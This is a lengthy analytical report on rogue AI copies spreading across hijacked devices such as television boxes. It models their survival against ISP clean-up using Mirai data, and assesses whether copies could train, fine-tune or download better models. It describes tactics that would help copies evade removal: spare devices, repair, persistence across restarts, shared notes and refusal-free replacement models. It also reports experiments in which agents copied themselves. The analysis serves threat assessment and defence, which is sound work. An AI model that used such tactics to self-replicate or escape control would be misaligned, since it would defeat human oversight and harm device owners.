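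The number of machines infected with Slammer, the 2003 worm, doubled within seconds. If a worm makes a copy every 10 seconds and each machine stays infected for a day, then R, the number of copies made from each infected machine before it is cleaned, is 8,640. Cleaning the machines ten times as fast would still leave R at 864, so such a worm keeps spreading until it runs out of vulnerable machines or networks block its traffic. On the same machines, an AI replicator that took two days to make a copy would have an R of 0.5 and die out. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days, which is close to how long owners often take to clean their devices, so removal could decide whether the population grows at all.

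### How fast people clean infected devices

The best evidence comes from a field experiment on Mirai, a botnet of hijacked cameras and routers. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues worked with a European internet provider with several million customers. Between November 2017 and April 2018, they randomly divided 123 customers with Mirai infections into three groups. The provider quarantined the first group, blocking all but 41 approved websites and showing these customers instructions for cleaning their devices. It emailed instructions to the second group and did not notify the third for 14 days.

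The researchers then watched each customer's connection for signs of Mirai. They counted a customer as never having been clean if that customer reappeared in the data during the three weeks after the 14 days. They also tracked the same provider's business customers, who received no notifications.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
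| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notification | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Business customers, no notification | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Emails made no measurable difference. Quarantine worked even though many customers misunderstood the problem. About a third of quarantined customers said they had run a virus scanner on a computer, which does nothing for an infected camera. But around 40 per cent disconnected a device, which would also stop an AI copy.

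The model needs a daily removal rate. If every infected device has the same chance of being cleaned each day, then

**r = −ln(share still infected) ÷ days**

With quarantine, 8 per cent of customers were still infected after 14 days, which gives a removal rate of 0.18 a day and a half-life of 3.8 days. Without notification, 26 per cent were still infected, which gives a removal rate of 0.096 a day and a half-life of 7.2 days.

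### Copies that need several devices at once

A sharded copy without spare devices stops when any one of its devices disappears, so the more devices it needs, the shorter its life:

**mean lifetime of a copy = 1 ÷ (number of devices × r)**

The table below applies the Mirai removal rates to Zhou and Freeman's estimates of how long a model on television boxes would take to set up a copy. Neither they nor Çetin and colleagues made this calculation, which assumes that a copy has no spare devices, every set-up succeeds, and new victims are always available. The 26-billion-parameter model runs on 15 boxes, as it did in Anthropic's test. The calculation assumes that the 9-billion-parameter model runs on four, each holding about 1.1 gigabytes of weights.

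| Copy | Clean-up | Mean lifetime | Set-up time | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 billion parameters, 15 boxes | No notification | 17 hours | 71–150 hours | 0.11–0.23 |
| 26 billion parameters, 15 boxes | Quarantine | 9 hours | 71–150 hours | 0.06–0.12 |
| 9 billion parameters, 4 boxes | No notification | 62 hours | 28–51 hours | 1.2–2.2 |
| 9 billion parameters, 4 boxes | Quarantine | 33 hours | 28–51 hours | 0.65–1.2 |

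The 15-box copies die out quickly even if nobody tells the owners about the infection. The four-box copies increase, doubling every 1.5 to 8 days. Quarantine brings them to about break-even. They still double every five days at the faster set-up time, but halve every three days at the slower one. Neither model can yet carry out the whole copying sequence on its own, so the figures apply to a more capable future model of the same size.

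The formula for R slightly overestimates the copies' growth because it treats copying as equally likely to finish at any moment. A set-up takes a certain amount of time, and an interrupted one may be wasted. In that case, the population grows only if more than half of the copies last long enough to finish a set-up, so a copy's half-life has to be longer than the set-up time. A four-box copy has a half-life of 43 hours without notification and 23 hours with quarantine. By this stricter test, the population grows if set-up takes 28 hours and shrinks if it takes 51. With quarantine, it shrinks in both cases.

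### How easily the result changes

The Mirai study was small. Of the 43 customers who received no notification, 11 were still infected after 14 days, and the 95 per cent confidence interval around that share corresponds to a mean lifetime of 44 to 92 hours for a four-box copy. The lower figure is shorter than the slower set-up time, so sampling error alone could change the projection from growth to decline.

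The removal rate also fell over time, contrary to the assumption that it was constant. In the group without notification, about 37 per cent of infections disappeared within an hour and half had gone after 66 hours, whereas the constant rate implies a half-life of 7.2 days. If 66 hours were the true half-life, a four-box copy would last only 24 hours on average and the population would die out. But Çetin and colleagues report that 60 per cent of these customers were clean after five days and only 74 per cent after 14. The removal rate over those last nine days was about 0.048 a day. At that rate, a four-box copy would last 125 hours and R would be between 2.4 and 4.5.

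The slower rate matters more for an older population. Copies on devices that people often switch off disappear early, so the survivors are mostly on devices that stay on for months. The business customers fit this pattern. They had more equipment that was probably always on, and their infections lasted three times as long as those of the households without notification. Even so, a 15-box copy on such long-lived devices would last only about 33 hours, less than half the time it needs to set up another copy.

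Mirai normally runs only in a device's working memory, so a restart removes it. Çetin and colleagues confirmed this by infecting seven devices in a laboratory and restarting them. They think restarts partly explain why so many infections disappeared without any notification, and they expected clean-up rates to fall once malware could survive a restart. If an AI copy kept its weights in permanent storage and set itself to start automatically, as some of Guan and colleagues' agents did, a restart would only interrupt it for a few minutes.

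Most of the laboratory devices were reinfected with Mirai within an hour of going back online, one of them in less than two minutes. Yet in an earlier part of the study, only 5 per cent of the 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined were infected again in the following five months. Çetin and colleagues could not explain the difference. If real homes are as easy to reinfect as the laboratory devices were, cleaning a device without fixing its weakness helps very little against a fast worm. It helps more against an AI model that needs days to set itself up again.

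Suppose a copy that needs 15 boxes also captures 15 spares, so that two boxes hold each set of layers. Its mean lifetime rises from 17 to 66 hours, still just short of the fastest set-up time. If it also replaces each lost box within six hours on average, it lasts about 15 days and R rises to between 2.5 and 5. Sending a replacement its 0.9 gigabytes of weights would take six minutes over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second, so most of the six hours would be available for finding another vulnerable box. Repair can therefore make the least viable case in the table grow, although constant searching could make the copy easier to notice.

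These set-up times assume that the model works out every installation for itself. In a hybrid like the one Tom's Hardware describes, a script could install the model on familiar kinds of box, cutting set-up from days to hours, though unfamiliar devices would still take days. A 15-box copy without spares would break even at a set-up time of 17 hours, or 12 by the stricter test. But if finding and breaking into new devices took an extra day, the four-box copy's copying time would rise to between 52 and 75 hours, a range that includes its mean lifetime of 62 hours.

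Scripts and spare devices both make a replicator behave more like ordinary malware. They matter more than modest errors in the Mirai figures because each can change how long a copy takes to make, or how long it lasts, by a factor of several.

### How many infections quarantine reaches

Internet providers are well placed to clean up household devices, because nearly 88 per cent of the Mirai-infected addresses that Çetin and colleagues observed worldwide were on broadband networks. But only a fraction of providers had a quarantine system. Running one costs money, and providers fear losing customers angry about being cut off. Noroozian also describes quarantine as effective but costly in the slides *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware*.

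Even the provider in the study quarantined only customers of its main consumer brand, and only after an outside monitoring service reported them. On a typical day, that service detected about a tenth of the infected customers in the researchers' most sensitive data. If quarantine reached one infected device in ten, the average removal rate would rise from 0.096 to just 0.104 a day, and the mean lifetime of a four-box copy would fall from 62 hours to 57. Coverage would be better over several weeks, because the service might report a customer one day after missing them on another. Still, the 92 per cent figure applies only to infections the provider knew about, so it is too optimistic for a whole population.

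Mirai was also relatively easy to detect because infected devices constantly probed random internet addresses, and each probe had a recognisable feature. A replicator that needed only a few new devices every few days might send far fewer probes. The messages between parts of a sharded model could reveal it instead, but nobody has measured how reliably providers would recognise them.

### Removing the last copies

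A slow replicator is most vulnerable when it has just started to spread. Even if R is above 1, a few early removals can end the outbreak by chance. In the simple model, the probability that one copy and all its descendants die out is 1 ÷ R, which is between 45 and 82 per cent for a four-box copy without quarantine. If ten copies start independently, the probability that all ten lines die out is 13 per cent at most.

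Defenders would also have far longer to respond than they had with Slammer. Two million boxes could hold 500,000 copies that each need four boxes. Reaching that number from one copy would take about 19 doublings, or between four weeks and five months at the rates above. If someone noticed the outbreak early, manufacturers could use that time to issue updates, and providers could use it to block the connections the copies use to spread.

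Removing most of a large population can still leave many devices infected. If quarantine cleaned 92 per cent of two million devices in 14 days, 160,000 would remain, enough to run 40,000 copies that each need four devices. If 4.8 per cent of the remaining devices then disappeared each day, it would take about eight months to reach the last one, even with no new infections.

The population can also grow in some places even when the average removal rate looks high enough. Four-box copies might die out in quarantined homes but continue to spread among office equipment that nobody restarts. At the business customers' clean-up rate, R would be between 1.9 and 3.5, and copies there could keep reinfecting homes that owners had already cleaned. Defenders therefore have to bring R below 1 in every group of devices large enough to sustain the copies. Even then, any dormant weights would remain in storage.

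NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* reports that Zhou and Freeman cite the Mirai clean-up results as grounds for quarantining infected homes, but also advise preparing for a world in which replicators "are here to stay". At the removal rate without notification, a population like the one they tested, with 15 boxes per copy and no spares, would shrink from 133,000 copies to one in about 11 days. Their warning is more plausible for a replicator that repairs itself, reuses its installation scripts and reaches networks that nobody cleans.

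## Engineering records: training on scattered machines, and what copies cannot do without training

Rogue copies that survive every clean-up still have only the model they started with. They can keep running it, but that doesn't make them more capable, while the people trying to remove them get better software and AI models. To keep pace, the copies would have to train a stronger successor or get one elsewhere. Training takes far more computation than making another copy, and it works best on chips that sit close together, where they are hardest to hide.

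### What training costs

A model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. Training on a token takes about three times as many, because after each prediction the computer works backwards through the model to find out how every weight should change. The backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward one, as Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains. The usual estimate is therefore

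**training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

For a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count.

Suppose that rogue copies had 40 H100s, roughly what Anthropic thought two million television boxes would be worth. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that. In a year, the copies could perform

**40 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 5 × 10²³ operations**

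This is about a thousandth of the 5 × 10²⁶ operations that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It would be enough to train a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens, provided the copies used the chips for nothing else all year. The 26-billion-parameter Gemma model would need at most about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ operations to write the 210,000 tokens that setting up a new copy might take. The training run takes as many operations as 280 million such set-ups.

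In a year, the 10,000 H100s that METR's researchers argued over could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, a quarter of the figure for training Grok 4, if they could work as a single cluster and the copies stopped using them to earn money.

Training also takes more memory than running a model. The machine has to store the weights, the planned change to each weight, and a running record of earlier changes, which together usually take about 16 bytes per parameter. A 27-billion-parameter model that runs on one gaming card, in 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, would need about 430 gigabytes, or six H100s, to train in the ordinary way.

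### Why the chips need fast links

In a data centre, each chip works through a different batch of text, calculates how the weights should change and shares the result with the other chips. They do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*.

Home internet connections are far too slow for training a large model across scattered machines. Epoch AI estimated that training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take roughly 5,000 years at an upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Each update would require transferring 671 billion 32-bit numbers twice, which takes about eight days, and the training run would need about 235,000 updates.

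Ordinary training also copes badly with machines that disappear, since no chip can start the next step until all have finished the last one. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, cite Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, which broke down unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Meta owned the chips, so it could swap in a spare and resume from a saved version. If infected devices were cleaned at the same rate as Mirai infections among people who hadn't been notified, a botnet of two million devices would lose about two every second.

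### Training with rare updates

Engineers have got round much of this by letting machines train separately and exchange what they have learned only occasionally. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. It works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains alone for many steps, usually 500 in the original tests.
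3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The difference represents everything it has learned in that round.
4. The sites exchange these differences, average them and apply the average to the starting weights. They all have the same model again, and the next round begins.

When the sites exchange data every 500 steps instead of every step, they send 500 times less of it, and Douillard and colleagues found only a small loss in quality. But the loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI notes that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. If that pattern held for 10,000 sites, they would need six times as much computation as a single cluster to reach the same result.

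The sites can also compress what they send. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so each block took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Each site adds the changes it leaves out to the next round's total and sends them once they have grown large enough.

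### What the largest runs have achieved

Volunteers have trained models together over the internet for years. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) reports that one run in 2021 took 22 days on consumer hardware, while a server with eight data-centre chips would have needed more than three months for the same job. That model was small by current standards. The table shows some of the largest runs since then. The operation counts are calculated from the formula above, except for Grok 4.

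| Model | Organiser and date | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants |
| Consilience 40B | Nous Research, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI, March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with the hardware |
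| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research, July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | Anyone with the hardware |
| Grok 4, for comparison | xAI, July 2025 | undisclosed | undisclosed | about 5 × 10²⁶ | One company |

INTELLECT-1 was trained with DiLoCo on up to 112 H100s, in 14 groups of eight. Each group trained for 38 minutes and then spent about 8 minutes exchanging updates. Covenant-72B was seven times as large, but each exchange took only 70 seconds after 20 minutes of training, so its chips were computing nearly 95 per cent of the time. Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to provide at least eight B200s, which are newer and faster than H100s. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 contributed at some point during the run.

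Training Covenant-72B took about as much computation as 40 H100s could supply in a year, so it is a good guide to what a fleet of that size could train. It answered 67 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 66 per cent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Consilience 40B scored 24 per cent in the same comparison, about what guessing would achieve with four options per question. Rogue copies that trained a model for a year could therefore end up with one much worse than those they could already download, including the 27-billion-parameter model that copied itself in the Palisade experiments.

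Pluralis-8B is a smaller model but a closer match for scattered hardware, since most of its 330 contributing machines had consumer graphics cards. Avraham and colleagues divided the model into seven stages, so that no card had to hold all of it, and cut the data passed between stages about a hundredfold. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40 days, yet the model learned almost as well as one trained in a data centre. In tests on a smaller model, training suffered only when more than about 15 per cent of the machines failed to take part in averaging the weights. Constantly losing machines would therefore slow a rogue training run but not necessarily stop it. However, hundreds of contributors with good cards processed only about 170,000 tokens a second, roughly what 22 H100s in three servers could manage.

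Covenant-72B may not have been the largest decentralised training run. 0G Labs (2026), a company that sells decentralised computing, announced in March that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model with China Mobile in July 2025, eight months before Covenant-72B. A model's size alone doesn't establish how much computation its training took, because that depends equally on the number of training tokens. 0G Labs has begun retraining the model in public and promises to release the weights and test results, which would make the claim easier to check.

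### How far scattered training trails the frontier

Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousand times less computation than the largest models of the day. But the computation used in internet runs had grown by a factor of about 20 a year since 2020, compared with 5 for frontier models. If both rates held, training over the internet would catch up in about five and a half years.

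Epoch AI doesn't expect that to happen this decade. It thinks engineers can probably solve the remaining bandwidth problems but doubts that anyone will assemble enough chips. It estimates the limit from two earlier projects. At its peak, Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4. Bitcoin mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, and that much spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. The training runs of 2026 have so far grown more slowly than the trend. Covenant-72B took only about 1.7 times as much computation as Consilience, and Pluralis-8B took far less.

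Folding@home and Bitcoin mining are poor comparisons for a population of rogue AI copies. People joined Folding@home to help and mine Bitcoin for the money, whereas owners of hijacked devices will disconnect them if they find out. A botnet of two million television boxes, with combined computing power equal to 40 H100s, would have about a sixtieth of Folding@home's peak computing power.

Large companies may also spread training over several places, but with very different equipment. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. A company could do this by linking its own data centres with dedicated fibre, but that would not help copies on household connections.

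Rogue copies capable of AI research might find more efficient training methods, but they would still be short of computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control* reports that Anthropic expects the pace of progress to depend almost entirely on available computing power once models can fully improve themselves. If so, rogue copies would be limited by the few chips they had, while AI companies could run the same kind of automated research on hundreds of thousands.

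### Training in secret

Everyone in these runs cooperated openly. Covenant AI rewarded participants for useful work, and Pluralis Research published its progress on a public dashboard. Organisers could rely on services that a rogue population would have to replace or hide. In Covenant-72B, participants exchanged updates through storage run by the internet company Cloudflare, and a validator tested the updates and chose which ones to use. Pluralis-8B was open to anyone, but a single program run by Pluralis Research admitted each machine and assigned it part of the model. Defenders could shut down services like these without finding any of the training machines.

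The traffic would also be hard to conceal. With the compression that Lidin and colleagues used, each participant sends about 2 gigabytes after each round and receives about 37 gigabytes from 19 others, for a total of nearly 40 gigabytes every 21 minutes. A 100-megabit home connection would need 50 minutes for the download alone. On average, each participant received more than ten thousand times as much data per second as one of Anthropic's television boxes would send while running a sharded model. Tom's Hardware's complaint about tremendous network traffic is fair for training, though it was too strong for inference.

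Governments already consider large training runs detectable. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance, calls centralised training an attractive target for regulation because it is easy to detect and only a few companies can afford it. The paper mainly warns that lawful developers could escape oversight by scattering their training. Rogue AI copies would face a harder version of the same choice, between a cluster that is easy to find and scattered machines that would take years to train anything useful.

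### Fine-tuning and learning by trial and error

Copies could fine-tune an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Lidin and colleagues turned Covenant-72B into a chatbot by fine-tuning it on 14.8 billion tokens, 1.3 per cent of the number used in its original training. Forty H100s could do that in about five days. Fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of records from successful break-ins would take one H100 about 11 hours, if the job fit in its memory. Such jobs often fit, because engineers can leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones. Other researchers have fine-tuned models of up to 20 billion parameters over slow connections, using compression like that used for Covenant-72B.

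Fine-tuning mostly improves how a model uses knowledge it already has. It made Covenant-72B much better at following instructions, but the model's MMLU score rose only from 67.1 to 67.4 per cent (the two tests differed slightly in format). Fine-tuning might teach a rogue copy to make fewer mistakes when installing itself, the step at which many agents in the Palisade experiments failed. It would be less likely to teach the copy to find new kinds of flaw in well-defended software. The copies would also need good examples to learn from, and they would have few if they rarely succeeded.

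*Reinforcement learning* can produce larger gains. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and a trainer adjusts the weights to make better attempts more likely. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which are ordinary inference and can run anywhere. In 2025, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 project used this method to improve a 32-billion-parameter model, with more than 800 machines contributing. Epoch AI reports that the machines making the attempts used about four times as much computing power as the ones doing the training.

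This arrangement suits rogue copies better than any other form of training. They already run the model on many machines, and a computer can easily check whether a new copy started. But they would still need some powerful machines to adjust the weights, and defenders would gain more by removing those than any of the others. Every update would also have to reach every copy. A 32-billion-parameter model is 64 gigabytes at 16 bits, and uploading it over a home connection at 20 megabits per second would take about seven hours, though the copies could send a compressed version.

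Slow devices cause a further difficulty because the attempts have to come from a recent version of the model, typically no more than two to five updates old. A group of television boxes would take about three days to generate an attempt of 100,000 tokens. If attempts could be at most five updates old, the trainer could update the model only once every 14 hours, and a hundred updates would take two months. Gaming computers would be about a hundred times as fast, so a population of copies that had captured enough of them could train this way. Prime Intellect trained its next, larger model, INTELLECT-3, in a single cluster instead of on scattered machines.

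### Upgrading by download

The cheapest way for rogue copies to get a better model is to use one that somebody else has trained. When a developer releases a stronger open-weight model that fits the same hardware, a copy could download and install it, then give it the copy's harness, stored notes and list of infected machines. Downloading a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter would take 18 minutes at 100 megabits per second. The copies would pay nothing for training, and the new model would be far better than any they could produce themselves.

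In Palisade's experiments and in Anthropic's emulated network, some agents installed a model other than their own on the machines they took over. This is the main step an agent would need to replace itself with a newer model, though the researchers were not testing it for that purpose. No one has reported an agent replacing itself with a newer model that then continued the spread.

The main uncertainty is whether the replacement model would continue the job. Its own training may lead it to refuse, as the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model often did for Air and colleagues. A criminal could choose a version that someone had retrained not to refuse. Copies could look for one too, but they would have to test it before relying on it.

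Switching to a new model is easiest when an agent's instructions are stored outside the weights. *Personality self replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes agents such as OpenClaw, whose character and memory consist of text files of about 50 kilobytes. Such an agent can change models and keep its files. If a model's aims came from its own training, replacing the weights would remove them, so the model might have a reason to avoid the upgrade. This distinction matters little to anyone cleaning an infected network if the harness keeps spreading either way.

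Copies that upgrade only by downloading can never be ahead of the best open-weight model that fits their machines. Defenders can download the same model on the same day, run it on better hardware and use closed models as well. The copies' rate of improvement would depend on the pace of open-weight releases, which neither they nor the defenders control, and companies could slow it by releasing fewer models. Training on scattered machines might partly offset such a slowdown, because its organisers usually publish their weights. Epoch AI expects this kind of training to produce larger open models that trail the frontier, so rogue copies might get their next upgrade from a project they could never run themselves.

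### Notes passed between copies

Copies can also improve without changing their weights, by writing down what worked. According to Centrum.cz and a Bulgarian report in 24 Chasa, *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса*, records of what earlier copies had done raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate in Anthropic's set-up tests from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent. The records therefore prevented between 29 and 71 per cent of the failures that occurred without them.

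This improvement could matter a great deal to a slow replicator. The earlier estimate for a 9-billion-parameter model on four television boxes assumed that every set-up succeeded, and gave between 1.2 and 2.2 new copies in the lifetime of each old one when nobody notified the owners. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, those figures have to be multiplied by the success rate:

| Success rate | New copies per copy | Population |
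|---|---|---|
| 45% (no notes) | 0.55–1.0 | Shrinks, or at best holds steady |
| 61% (notes, lower result) | 0.74–1.3 | Could go either way |
| 84% (notes, upper result) | 1.0–1.9 | Holds steady or grows |

In this rough calculation, passing on a text file has the same effect as making the television boxes nearly twice as fast. The success rate comes from a mixture of hardware, some of it powerful, and television boxes may be easier or harder to set up, so the exact figures mean little. But the calculation does show that the population could go from shrinking to growing without training or better chips.

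Notes are also small enough to travel like ordinary malware, as the shared password file did in the worm experiment by Guan and colleagues. A useful note about one model of television box would help with every other box of that model for as long as people used that model.

But notes can't replace training altogether. The model has to read them, which takes time on a slow device and uses working memory that it may need for the task. They cover only problems that some copy has already solved, so they help least with an unfamiliar defence. A small model may also be unable to follow good advice, just as the smaller models in Anthropic's emulated network gained little from being able to ask a larger one for help. Defenders who capture one machine can read its notes to learn which weaknesses the copies rely on, and perhaps plant false notes.

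The result comes from one company's study of one small model. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told AFP that the research was unsurprising and matched other recent findings, but that nobody had independently verified it (*Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets*, 2026). Repeating the test of inherited notes would require only an open-weight model and a few kinds of computer.

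### Falling behind while staying alive

A population of copies that can't train is easier to contain over time, but not necessarily to remove. If the copies kept the same model for three years, defenders would learn how it behaves, write detection rules for its software and use newer models to find and fix the flaws it exploits. New infections would become rarer and clean-ups faster. Once each copy made fewer than one replacement on average, the population would start to shrink, even if nobody could locate every copy.

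Patches protect only machines that somebody maintains. A television box that never receives an update has the same flaws after three years, and an ageing model can exploit them as well as it ever did. Ordinary malware has survived this way with no ability to improve. Security companies were still finding Conficker, a worm from 2008, on large numbers of computers more than ten years later, long after Microsoft had fixed the flaw it used.

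How much the lack of training helps defenders also depends on which model escaped. Copies of an open-weight model could keep upgrading by downloading newer models, so they might stay about as far behind the defenders as they were on the first day. Copies of a stolen frontier model would start out ahead of every public model, so for a while they would have nothing better to download. Their advantage would shrink as the AI companies trained successors, and defenders would benefit most from limiting the number of copies in the first months, while the stolen model was still among the best in the world.

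## Trend data: how fast the hardware requirement is falling

Rogue copies that upgrade by downloading models can use only those that fit on the machines they hold. Hardware limits therefore block a given ability only while it requires a data centre. Researchers have measured how long this requirement usually lasts for general ability, but not for self-copying.

### From the frontier to a gaming card

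Epoch AI measured the time between the release of the model with the best score on a benchmark and the release of the first model that matched that score and could run on one consumer graphics card. In 2025 the delay was 6 to 12 months, according to a copy of the analysis on Longterm Wiki. The card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, and Epoch AI counted models of up to 40 billion parameters as small enough to run on it.

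The comparison used two sets of exam questions (GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro), a website where people vote for the better of two answers (LMArena), and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. A self-copying agent needs a rather different skill, operating a computer for hundreds of steps without losing track of its task. Epoch AI also warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

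### The open-weight lag

Large open-weight models catch up sooner because they don't have to fit on a gaming card. Epoch AI tracks them with its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

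Epoch AI's "not significantly better" standard is generous to open models. Epoch resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated the scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When the open model had to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch calculates elsewhere that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress, which is closer to the six-month lag than to the headline figure.

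Other measures give a similar range. Using the Artificial Analysis index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, the large model from Anthropic's copying test, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a longer lag on a version of the ECI limited to cyber skills, where the best open model was GLM-5.3.

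| What the test measures | Period or model | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (ECI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ability (ECI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| General ability (Artificial Analysis) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cyber skills (Cyber ECI) | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

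The cyber figure is the most relevant to a copy that has to break into machines. The general figures are probably too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions their developers have not seen. The LessWrong analysis *how far behind are open models* concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although some private testers may have used outside hosting companies that ran the open models badly. Epoch AI notes that the leading companies don't always release their best models, which also hides part of the gap.

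### How much smaller models get each year

Release dates show when a small model caught up, but not how fast the necessary size is shrinking. Xiao, Cai and colleagues measured this in *Densing law of LLMs* (2025). They trained a series of small reference models and used them to estimate how a model's benchmark score rises with its size. For any other model, they then worked out how many parameters a reference model would need to get the same score, and divided that number by the parameters the model really had:

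**capability density = parameters a reference model would need ÷ actual parameters**

A 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. Among open models released since early 2023, the highest density doubled about every 3.5 months. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls about 11-fold a year.

The densing law gives a rough idea of how much longer an ability takes to reach hardware weaker than a gaming card. A television box with 2.5 gigabytes free can hold about 5 billion parameters at 4 bits each, an eighth of the 40 billion that Epoch AI allowed for the RTX 5090. Density would have to double three times to make up the difference, which would take another 10 or 11 months. A single box would then be about a year and a half to two years behind the frontier. This assumes that the trend holds for very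 small models, which have little room to store facts, and that high scores on familiar benchmarks reflect real ability.

Estimates of efficiency vary enormously, partly because they measure different things.

| What falls, for a given level of ability | Source | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation, 2012 to 2023 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | about 3-fold |
| Training computation, estimated with the ECI | Epoch AI | about 6-fold |
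| Training computation needed to catch up with an earlier model | *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | perhaps 60-fold |
| Price of running a model | *The Price of Progress* (2025) | 5- to 10-fold |
| Number of parameters | Xiao and colleagues | about 11-fold |

Only the last row directly concerns the memory a rogue copy needs. A model that takes less computation to train isn't necessarily smaller, and developers often use extra computation to train a small model so that it takes less to run. Prices fall partly because companies compete and chips improve, as *The Price of Progress* points out, so a 10-fold drop in price doesn't mean that a model needs a tenth of the hardware.

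The 60-fold estimate is for catching up with stronger models, which is easier than reaching their level first because a developer can train a small model on a stronger one's output, a method called distillation. The blogger thezvi, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, says that GLM-5.2 came from distilling Claude. If small models improve largely through distillation, their progress depends on frontier models continuing to improve and being available to copy.

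### Anthropic's projection for the end of 2026

According to Tom's Hardware, Zhou and Freeman used past gains in the ECI to forecast that a model of at most 30 billion parameters would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. GLM-5.2 was the weakest model to complete their copying sequence, so they used its general ability as the threshold and the trend for small models to estimate when one would reach it. The Straits Times adds that Anthropic expected small weight-based replicators "soon after" a small model matched GLM-5.2.

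Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check. Yi-34B scored 117.4 in November 2023, and the hosted version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which is about the same size, scored 144.9 in February 2026, a gain of about 12 points a year. At that rate, models of this size would reach 155 at the end of 2026. GLM-5.2's predecessor, GLM-5.1, scored 149.9. If GLM-5.2 is level with GPT-5.4, the closed model it matched in yaroslavvb's comparison, it would score about 156, and small models would reach that score in early 2027.

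The projection is therefore reasonable, but the date is much less certain than it sounds. The uncertainty interval around the Qwen model's score runs from 141 to 151, which equals ten months of progress at this rate. The densing law suggests a later date. GLM-5.2 has about 25 times as many parameters as a 30-billion-parameter model, so the smaller model would need 4.6 doublings of density to match it, which would take until October 2027. That date is probably too late, because GLM-5.2 is a mixture of experts and uses only 40 billion parameters for each token, according to the software developer Simon Willison. A common rule of thumb treats such a model as equivalent to an ordinary one of about 170 billion parameters, which would bring the date forward to March 2027.

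A bigger problem is that general ability may not predict copying ability. The table compares each model's Epoch AI score with the share of its runs that produced a working copy in Air and colleagues' experiments, excluding runs where the model refused. The Claude and GPT models were installing a Qwen model, not themselves.

| Model | ECI score | Working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 143.4 | 6% |
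| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 144.9 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.7 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.3 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.1 | 33% |

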